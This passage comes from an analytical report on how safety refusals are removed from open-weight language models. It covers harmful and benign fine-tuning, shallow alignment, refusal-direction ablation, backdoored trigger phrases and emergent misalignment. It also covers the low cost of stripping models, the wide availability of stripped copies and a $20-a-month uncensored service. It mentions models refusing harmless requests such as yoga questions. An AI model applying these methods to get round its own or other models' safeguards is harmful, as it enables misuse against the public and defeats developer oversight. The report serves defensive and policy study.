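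An attack success rate of 16% is worrying for a company deploying a customer-service model, but an adversary who needs dependable help over a long project would still find the model frustrating to use. Benign data is therefore mainly a danger to honest developers, though adversaries can fall back on it if they can't get harmful data past an inspection.

A third kind of data looks harmless but comes from someone who means harm. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught a model to think of itself as completely obedient. Training on them raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 72.1% for Llama 2. The test requests used the same framing as the training examples, but that framing alone had not been enough to get past the original models' safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses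 with harmless answers, and studies when the compliance learned from these pairs extends to harmful requests.

### Why so little is enough

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the first few tokens are a refusal, the rest will normally continue it, so training can produce refusals by changing only the probabilities of those first tokens.

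The researchers tested this by comparing safety-trained models with the base models they came from. At each position k in a harmful answer, they calculated how far apart the two models' predictions were:

D(k) = Σ P(w) · log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to w as the next token, Q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D(k) is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D(k) was much larger at the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained model behaved much like one without safety training once it was past the opening of a harmful answer.

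A second test showed that opening an answer with a refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even without any safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. Forcing its answers to start with a refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Ordinary training methods tend to produce this pattern. People who write ideal answers for training do not write ones that start to explain a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

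Shallow refusals are also quick to undo. In fine-tuning, the loss on a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a token in the middle a probability of 0.5. The losses are about 6.9 and 0.7, so training has the largest effect on the opening, which is where the refusal is. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on harmful completions changed the model's predictions most for the first tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, and to 87.9% after six.

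The evidence that this is causal comes from a defense by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety behavior lasted longer when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the opening tokens. But the opening cannot be the whole explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack by Kazdan and colleagues that gets around defenses protecting only the opening by training on harmless requests whose answers first refuse and then comply. The depth of refusal also depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

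The other main explanation is that safety training leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model has little to learn from fine-tuning. The small losses of utility in the 2023 experiments fit this, as does the spread of the effect from one training prompt to 44 categories. The effect spread less in an image generator. Russinovich and colleagues applied their method to a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, using prompts about sexual content only. The rate of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that the image model had never learned some of the harmful concepts well, so the method had less to expose.

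A weakened model also seems to keep its ability to recognize harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the internal activity of each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. The separation between the two kinds of request is

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless ones) / spread of the scores

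At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned model had 97% to 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation at that position (rank correlation −0.87).

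The fine-tuned models thus still represent a request as harmful while processing it, but the signal fades just before they answer. However, a probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Fine-tuning also disturbs this last position more generally. A probe for request length lost some of its separation there too, though less than the harmfulness probe did in models with weakened refusals.

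Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring sharpness, which is how much the probability of a given response changes when the weights shift slightly in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. This would explain why a little training can severely weaken refusal while leaving knowledge largely intact. They also found that a few safety examples restored refusal, and that adding a fixed refusal-style opening, without changing the weights, cut attack success by 50%. Such easy recovery suggests that the model had not forgotten what is harmful.

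One result from GRP-Obliteration seems to contradict this. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate how harmful 100 requests were, from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 before training to 5.96 afterwards, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. They take this as a sign that the model's notion of harm had changed. But the model produces a rating, like any other answer, after the point where Cao and colleagues saw the signal fade, so the ratings could fall even if the earlier recognition survived. GRP-Obliteration also used a harmful prompt and a reversed reward for training, while Cao and colleagues used harmless examples. Nobody appears to have run the probes on a model stripped by GRP-Obliteration, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

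The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably partly right. If the model's knowledge and its recognition of harm are intact, and refusal depends on a weak link between that recognition and the first words of the answer, training has very little to change.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples from a single domain can also make its behavior broadly unaligned. Russinovich and colleagues describe this effect, called emergent misalignment, citing work by Betley and colleagues.

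Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehavior is broad but uneven, so a model may go wrong on some test questions and not on others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The training also shifted internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, which may be how the effect spreads. The researchers tried different training schedules to get a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example of one.

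Emergent misalignment differs from safety removal. An adversary wants a model that reliably answers dangerous requests, so one that misbehaves unpredictably on ordinary questions is not much use. The finding matters more to companies that adapt models, because a few unsafe training examples on one subject could affect answers on other subjects that nobody thought to test.

### What defenders can still do with data

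Restricting access to collections of harmful completions was never a strong control, and it now does almost nothing to prevent the removal of safety behavior. When an attack required a hundred examples, deleting such collections from public sites would have inconvenienced some adversaries, but not those who generated examples with other models, as Yang and colleagues did. An adversary can write ten examples without a collection, and an attack that uses one prompt with no answer requires no harmful completions at all. Russinovich and colleagues got similar results on three models from two different sets of harmful requests, so the choice of prompts hardly matters either. Those sets are public because evaluators need them, and withdrawing them would hurt safety testing more than it would hurt adversaries.

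Only a provider that runs the training itself can check the training data, and how much openly harmful data it catches depends heavily on the quality of the check. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over their hundred harmful examples. The tools flagged only 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers, but GPT-4 acting as a judge flagged all hundred, so a good check for openly harmful data was already possible then.

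The same judge flagged none of the ten examples that taught obedience. Checks limited to the worst categories, such as weapons, can also fail, because one mild request was enough to affect all 44 categories in Microsoft's test. With reinforcement learning, the uploaded data may contain no answers, so an inspector has to look for signs of bad intent in what the reward favors.

Allowing a small share of harmful examples in a large data set is risky, but dilution does make the attack less effective. In TamperBench's weakened attack, at most 2% of the data was harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 under this attack, not much above the benign average of 0.35, but Qwen3-8B scored 0.56. The training was also brief, so these figures do not show that 2% is a safe limit.

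*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each example by its likely effect on safety instead of its content, because benign examples that damage safety can pass filters built for harmful text. These scores would be much more useful if a few examples cause most of the damage, as He and colleagues found with Llama 2, than if random examples are nearly as damaging, as Guo and colleagues found. A provider would have to test which is true of its own model before relying on the scores.

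Testing the model after training, which Microsoft also recommends, is more reliable than inspecting the data because it works whatever caused the damage. Probes might give an earlier warning. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, the separation just before the answer had halved an eighth of the way through training. By then, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

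Whoever runs the training can also mix in examples of refusal. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful completions produced a harmfulness rate of 91.8%, and adding 100 refusals lowered it to 23%. When the model was fine-tuned on harmless instructions, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. The original model was safer than any of these fine-tuned versions.

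These measures protect honest companies from accidents and give a provider some control over its customers. But an adversary training downloaded weights on a private machine will not run the tests or add the refusals. Tests can mislead even a provider, since Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how to train a model to give harmful answers only when the request contains a secret phrase.

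## Whether an adversary with the weights needs to train the model

An adversary who holds a model's weights can often suppress its refusals without training it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's internal activity in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Refusal ablation came from this finding.

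### One direction in the model's activity

While a language model processes a request, its layers pass along a list of numbers, called its internal activity. In the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a pattern of change in which the list's numbers rise or fall in fixed proportions. If the list had only two numbers, they might average (2, 5) for harmless requests and (6, 8) for harmful ones. The difference, (4, 3), is a direction, and a researcher can measure how far the activity for any new request lies along it.

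Arditi and colleagues found a direction for each model by comparing its average activity on harmful and harmless requests. That comparison shows only a correlation, because the direction might reflect something other than refusal, such as a difference in vocabulary. To test whether the direction affects refusal, they suppressed it. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers strengthened the direction, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

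The researchers chose each direction partly because it had these effects, but they confirmed the effects on requests they had not used to choose it. They did not establish what the direction represents. It could be refusal itself or a related idea such as danger.

Some jailbreaks may act on the same direction. In a small Qwen model, adding a nonsensical string to harmful requests bypassed refusal and lowered activity along the direction to about the level for harmless requests. The test used one string on one model, so it does not show how jailbreaks work in general.

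Suppressing refusal this way requires no harmful completions, because the model can already write them, and no gradients, because an adversary can find the direction by running the model on requests and recording its activations. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time edit to the weights has the same effect as suppressing the direction while the model runs, so an adversary can save and copy the edited model like any other.

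### What ablation still requires

The adversary needs the weights because a service that only returns text does not let users read or change the model's internal activity. They also need both harmful and harmless sample requests. Arditi and colleagues used 160 of each, and later researchers have used as few as 32 of each. These samples are easy to get, since public safety tests contain plenty of harmful requests.

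| Method | Requests | Harmful completions | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful completions | Ten or more, harmful | Yes | Yes |
| GRP-Obliteration | One, harmful | None supplied, but the model writes them during training | Yes |
| Refusal ablation | Dozens to hundreds, harmful and harmless | No | No |

The last requirement is enough memory to run the model. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. This is more memory than a home computer usually has, but anyone who plans to use the modified model needs it anyway. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of modifying a model of this size at under $5.

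Public programs carry out the edit, which lowers the skill required, but not all of them work on every model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four of them on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion weights. One handled all 16, while another supported only five. For a model with an unusual design, an adversary might have to adapt a program or wait for someone else to do it.

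### Refusal in several dimensions

Later studies found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. It found regions of such directions spanning up to five dimensions. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their internal activity consists of more numbers.

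Some of these directions are almost independent, so suppressing one barely changes how strongly the model expresses another. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, suppressing four or more independent directions together produced more harmful answers than suppressing the one direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks the model cannot do. They calculated a direction for each kind and measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of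 direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded.

Suppression was less uniform. A direction calculated from one kind of refusal reversed from 0% to 74% of a model's refusals, depending on the kind and the model. A single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81% in Gemma 2 9B and 87% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core. Their figures count only whether the model stopped refusing, so some answers may have been useless.

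These findings offer a defender limited reassurance, because suppressing one well-chosen direction still removed most refusals in these models. If refusal had several fully separate mechanisms, most refusals would have remained. The extra dimensions make ablation less dependable, however. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, notes that a poor choice of sample requests can fail to produce a working direction. An adversary could search more thoroughly, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, but their search used gradients and short harmful answers written by the model itself. It would therefore take more resources than simple ablation, although the model's weights stay fixed during the search.

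### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model's recognition of harm also appears to be separate from its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a direction for each. Strengthening either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test that would tell them apart. They added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

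The "Certainly" result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a push toward refusing should have produced "No". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The model may still have classified the request as harmless, or, as a reader of the researchers' summary pointed out, the push may simply have favored the word "No".

The study also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal recognition of harm. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests after refusals had weakened. A company that hosts a model could use this internal recognition to detect dangerous requests. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, a detector built from Qwen2's internal activity was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to detect such requests.

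### Differences between models

How well ablation works can depend on whether the model runs with a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often place before the user's request. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, the ablated 70-billion-weight Llama 2 answered 4.4% of 159 harmful requests with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The prompt made almost no difference for the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, which answered 78.0% with it and 79.2% without. Anyone running their own copy can leave the prompt out, so a developer who tests only with the prompt could seriously underestimate the risk.

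Even with a single program, Young found large differences between models. After ablation, eight models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. Zephyr-7B, which refused 2, had not been explicitly trained for safety, so it had little safety behavior to remove. The high counts are probably overestimates, because Young counted refusals by keyword matching. On a separate set of 900 answers, this method counted 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%.

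Models that kept more of their refusals also changed more in how they began their answers to harmless requests (correlation 0.87, though over only eight models). An adversary may therefore get worse answers from a resistant model, as well as fewer of them. One of the two models that changed most was a Qwen 2.5 model. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise found that most of the simple directions they calculated for that family had severe side effects, though an adversary needs only one direction that works.

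The damage to a model's abilities ranges from negligible to serious. Scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and math stayed within the margin of error for 11 of the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied. Truthfulness scores fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The truthfulness test covers misinformation and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss, so some change is unsurprising.

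Young's worst case was much more severe. One program cut the math accuracy of Yi-1.5-9B from 70.9% to 52.1%, but another left it at 72.4%. The loss therefore came from how the first program made the edit, and an adversary could have avoided it by trying a different program. Poor results from one ablated copy, such as the Ministral model that fell to chance level on a knowledge test, don't show that the original model resists ablation.

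### Ablation compared with training

Training has produced more consistent results across models than ablation. In Russinovich and colleagues' comparison, GRP-Obliteration beat ablation on average, though on GPT-OSS-20B the ablated copy had higher success rates on three of five safety tests, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Training is probably more consistent because it keeps adjusting the weights in response to the model's answers, whereas a simple ablation makes one edit based on a measurement that may be poor.

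Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got the opposite result on an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Ablation succeeded on 99% of harmful requests and fine-tuning on 76.6%. The 99% may overstate ablation's success, because the paper's main tests count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit gets a harmful answer. An adversary who wants one dependable model would do less well. On a specially defended version of the model, the best of 96 succeeded on 73% of requests, while a single version chosen in advance succeeded on 58%. Still, one version of the edit lowered the ordinary model's score on MMLU, the knowledge test, only from 68% to 67%.

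Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench can't be used to compare training with refusal ablation, because its nine attacks don't include ablation. No study reviewed here tests both methods on the same models with the same number of attempts and a limit on lost utility. On current evidence, training seems more reliable, but ablation often seems good enough for an adversary who can't train the model.

### The largest models

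Evidence about ablation is thinnest for the largest open-weight models, which matter most. Arditi and colleagues' largest model had 72 billion weights, and they warned that their findings might not hold for larger models. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion weights or more. Russinovich applied ablation to eight newer models, the largest with 122 billion weights, while developing a defense that takes effect after refusal is removed. By then, leading open-weight models included GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, about 23 times as many as the largest model Russinovich tested.

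There is reason to expect ablation to work at least partly on very large models. It worked across a fortyfold range of sizes in 2024, and Russinovich says that stripped copies of nearly every popular release appear publicly within days. But larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions, or have backup mechanisms that smaller ones lack. They also need more memory. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, so most individuals would have to rent machines. A developer releasing a model of this size should test ablation on it, since a lack of published results is not evidence that the model resists.

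### Controls that depend on training

An adversary who uses ablation never has to submit data to a fine-tuning service, so the provider has nothing to screen. Limits on training hardware and rules requiring companies to report large training runs would also miss this adversary. A cloud company that monitored its rented machines for signs of training would see only a model answering a few hundred requests, which looks like ordinary use. A hardware limit strict enough to prevent ablation would have to stop everyone from running the model, including legitimate users of the open weights.

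Even a perfect safeguard against training would therefore leave another way to remove refusals. Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from using either method, as long as nobody steals the weights and the hosted service does not let users read or alter the model's internal activity.

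## What removal costs in computing power, money and skill

Removing a model's safety behavior usually costs much less than running the modified model. In October 2023, researchers removed it from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and by July 2024 the price was under $2.50. The leading open-weight models are now far larger, and the highest reported price for stripping one is about $1,200. Renting machines to run such a model costs hundreds of dollars a day or more. An adversary can avoid most of these costs, and the need for most of the skill, by using a copy that someone else has already stripped.

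### Reported prices

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a single chip to fine-tune Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Afterwards, the largest model refused only about 1% of requests in two harmful-request test sets and kept its performance on two tests of general ability. One chip was enough because they combined LoRA with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At half a byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140 and fits on one data-center chip.

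*Badllama 3* (2024) reports much lower prices for the next generation of Meta's models. Standard fine-tuning removed safety behavior from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version in five minutes for under 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes and one minute. The smaller model could also be stripped in half an hour on a free online computing service. The study credits better algorithms for cutting the computing time from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

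Prices for the much larger models of 2026 are harder to estimate. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* is a one-person study of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Renting chips for the whole project cost $650, and repeating it might cost $150. But $150 would not buy a fully stripped copy, because the study altered the model's internal activity while it ran, and this worked much less well on refusals than on the model's bias toward the Chinese Communist Party.

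*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) examines refusal ablation on a model with 320 billion weights. It lists the requirements as the weights, a few hundred harmful prompts, eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and about five minutes to write the changed weights to disk. At $3.60 per chip per hour, the rate in the Kimi K2.5 study, even a full hour on all eight chips would cost about $29.

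The highest figure, about $1,200, is for removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. It comes from a personal blog (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*), so it deserves less weight than researchers' accounts of their own spending.

| Date | Model | Weights | Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2 chat (Lermen and colleagues) | 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Under $200 |
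| June 2024 | Several chat models (Arditi and colleagues) | About 70 billion | Ablation | Under $5 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 (*Badllama 3*) | 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Under $2.50 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 (*Badllama 3*) | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | Under $0.50 |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*) | About 1 trillion | Altering internal activity, with limited success | $650, or perhaps $150 to repeat |
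| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Vonk) | Not given | Not given | About $1,200 |

The price of removing safety behavior from a model of a given size has therefore fallen sharply, but the price for a leading model may not have fallen, because leading models have grown. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few studies that used different methods and counted different expenses. Whether the price for a leading model has fallen matters little to a defender, because most people with a job in a rich country can afford $1,200.

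These prices cover computing but not labor. A specialist who charged $100 an hour and needed two working days would cost $1,600, more than any computing bill in the table. In the Kimi K2.5 study, about $500 of the $650 was spent on computing to work out what to do, which someone repeating the work would not need.

An adversary can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards without removing them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they describe in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

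Strong resistance to jailbreaks does not make a model's safety behavior expensive to remove. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

### How much computing the training takes

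A rough calculation shows why removal is so cheap. When a model processes one token, it performs about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. For 70 billion weights and a million tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^6, or about 4 × 10^17. A million tokens is a generous allowance. It would cover 100 harmful completions of 500 tokens each, with the training program going through the whole set 20 times. LoRA also needs somewhat less computing than the formula gives, because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

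A data-center chip that performs 10^14 useful operations per second would finish in about 70 minutes, which costs roughly $4 at $3.60 an hour. *Badllama 3* reports 45 minutes and under $2.50 for a model of this size, so the estimate is about right.

Ablation takes even less computing power. Suppose an adversary runs the same model on 320 requests, the number Arditi and colleagues used, with 50 tokens in each. With no gradient to compute, this takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 16,000 operations, or about 2 × 10^15. This is nearly 200 times less than the training, although the adversary would also need some trial runs to choose a direction that works.

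Removing safety behavior takes far less computing than regulators look for when they use computing to identify modified models. One threshold in European Union guidance is a third of 10^25 operations, and it helps decide when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties for it. This is about 8 million times the estimate for fine-tuning. The chip that finished the removal in 70 minutes would need about 1,000 years to reach the threshold. To reach it, an adversary would have to train the 70-billion-weight model on 8 trillion tokens, which is enough text to pretrain a model from scratch.

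Even for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, training on a million tokens would take at most 1.7 × 10^19 operations, about 1/200,000 of the threshold. The true figure is lower because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

A threshold this high can identify companies that retrain a model extensively, but it will miss safety removal. A threshold low enough to catch removal would also catch hospitals and law firms that adapt a model to their own documents, since that training can use as much computing power or more.

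### The cost of running the result

The main difficulty in running a large model is memory. Kimi K3 uses only part of its weights for each token, but different tokens need different parts, so a machine has to keep all the weights in memory to answer at normal speed. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

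The actual requirement is slightly higher, probably because the developer stored some weights at higher precision. Forkast, a news site, gives the size of the K3 download as about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 such chips, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on.

Nvidia's newer H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the work requires fewer chips. The table shows the estimated cost of renting H200s for models of different sizes, using the rate of $3.60 per chip per hour from the Kimi K2.5 study. Actual prices vary by provider and contract.

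| Model | Weights | H200 chips | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at four bits per weight | 8 billion | None, runs on a good home computer | None | None |
| Llama 3 at four bits per weight | 70 billion | 1 | $3.60 | $86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 5 | $18 | $432 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 | $29 | $691 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | At least 12 | $43 | $1,037 |

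The chip count for GLM-5.2 comes from Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. It is higher than the count for Kimi K2.5, a larger model, most likely because it is based on more bits per weight. Saxe expects compressed versions to need less hardware.

At these rates, running a leading model soon costs more than stripping its safety behavior. Running Kimi K2.5 for eight hours costs about as much as repeating the study of it. If stripping Kimi K3 cost $1,200, renting the hardware to run it would exceed that sum in 28 hours.

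The 20 data-center chips for Kimi K3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few individuals could afford but a company, university, government or rich criminal group could. Owning the machines gives an adversary the most privacy, because no outside company can notice what they are doing. Keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but the model then answers very slowly. That might suit someone with a few important questions but not someone running an automated hacking campaign.

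Renting makes the largest models affordable to many more people. A weekend with Kimi K3 would cost about $2,100, and an adversary who prepared the questions in advance might not need longer. The cloud company would not normally see what the customer asked the model, but it would have the customer's account and payment details, which could help an investigator.

Using a third-party host is even cheaper because many customers share the same machines. Eight H200s cost about $21,000 a month at the rate in the table. A host charging $20 a month could cover that with about 1,040 subscribers, provided the machines could handle their requests. The customer doesn't need to own hardware or know how to run a model, but has to trust the host with every question.

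Size therefore protects a model only against adversaries who can't rent machines or find a host, and only for tasks that need a model that large. Someone writing threatening messages could manage with a model of 8 billion weights and a home computer. For cyberattacks, where large models are much more useful, removing safety behavior may be the smaller expense or unnecessary. In tests that Forkast described, Kimi K3 with its original weights helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) "without pushback".

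### Copies that someone else has stripped

Most people who want a stripped model can download one that someone else has already stripped. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a study of a defense against ablation, cites an audit that found over 8,600 modified copies from about 1,300 accounts. More than half were in a format intended for home computers. Together, the copies had been downloaded tens of millions of times.

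These counts are only a rough guide to the danger. Many entries are probably the same model in different sizes or formats, and a tag doesn't prove that the removal worked. One person or automated program can also account for many downloads. But counting by tag misses unlabeled copies and those on other sites. The counts still show that ready-made copies are plentiful and that people use them.

Tests of a few copies with safety behavior removed suggest that some comply with most harmful requests. A 2026 pilot study of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that counters terrorists' use of the internet, included two such copies that third parties had published on mainstream model-sharing sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals.

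The pilot gave each model one attempt at each request and used no jailbreaks, so the results for the stripped copies are close to what a beginner would get. But two stripped copies cannot represent thousands of them, and the pilot averaged only about 90 answers per model.

Stripped copies of leading models are also available. Stokel-Walker found one of GLM-5.3 whose creator claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The claim is plausible, although creators have a reason to exaggerate. In one set of tests by Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request.

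Downloading a stranger's copy risks installing malicious code. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public models on the site. Five contained malicious code, including two advertised as uncensored that hid a program for taking control of the user's computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. This risk might lead a cautious adversary to remove the safety behavior themselves, but five malicious models among millions won't deter many.

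### Access for $20 a month

By September 2026, a customer could pay for a stripped model as easily as for an ordinary chatbot. Wright (2026), in the Gizmodo article *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, described a startup in Palo Alto, California, that had just launched a service built on GLM-5.3. The company used a form of refusal ablation and advertised the result for offensive cyber work that other models refuse. A subscription cost $20 a month, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*.

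A customer now needs only an account and $20. The startup supplies the weights, method, machines and skill. It claims that the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged, which is possible, though ablation changes them in some models.

Some people who are not adversaries also want models that refuse less. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Security professionals who are paid to attack their clients' systems need help with tasks that look like crimes. A service that never refuses would give them that help, but it would also help criminals.

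A paid service is still easier to control than a download, because the company hosting the stripped model is in charge of its safeguards. The startup told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it has kept or added some limits. It could also limit help with weapons, keep records and close suspicious accounts.

The company mostly decides for itself whether to use that control. Wright found no US federal policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Authorities could at least identify and contact a startup in California, but they would have far less influence over a similar service in an uncooperative country.

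### How one person's skill becomes everyone's

Skill differs from the other requirements because one person can supply it for everyone else. Chips that one adversary is using are unavailable to others, and money can be spent only once, but a stripped model works equally well for everyone who downloads it. If a specialist spends 40 hours working out how to strip a new model and 10,000 people download the result, the skilled work comes to about 14 seconds per user.

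People without the skill to modify a model can use a specialist's work. The specialist can publish the whole modified model, which users then only have to run, or just the add-on if the specialist used LoRA. *Badllama 3* describes an add-on of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its refusals instantly. The full 70-billion-weight model is more than a thousand times as large. Such a small add-on is easy to send privately, so deleting it from a public site does little to stop people who already know about it.

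Public removal programs let beginners also strip models that nobody has stripped yet. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes automated programs that run on a consumer graphics chip, search for good settings and require no expertise in machine learning. These programs don't reduce the memory a very large model needs, so a beginner with a home computer is limited to smaller models.

A developer can't rely on the average adversary being unskilled, because one skilled person can strip the model and share the result. Someone will almost certainly do this for a popular model. It is less certain for an obscure model with an unusual design, and beginners might be unable to get a stripped version for a while because no specialist has taken an interest.

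An adversary who has stripped a model's safety behavior still has to ask it useful questions, recognize wrong answers and carry out the crime, although models increasingly help with these steps too. *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites a controlled study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks with possible harmful uses as people with only the internet.

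In cybersecurity, models can do much of the work themselves. Vonk describes a test in which GLM-5.3 examined a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of attention from an Anthropic researcher. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. However, the researcher was an expert, and a beginner might have given the model a worse start or failed to notice when it went wrong.

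### Which companies can still act

Once copies are in circulation, the original developer has almost no control over them, and less than the companies that store, run and sell access to stripped models.

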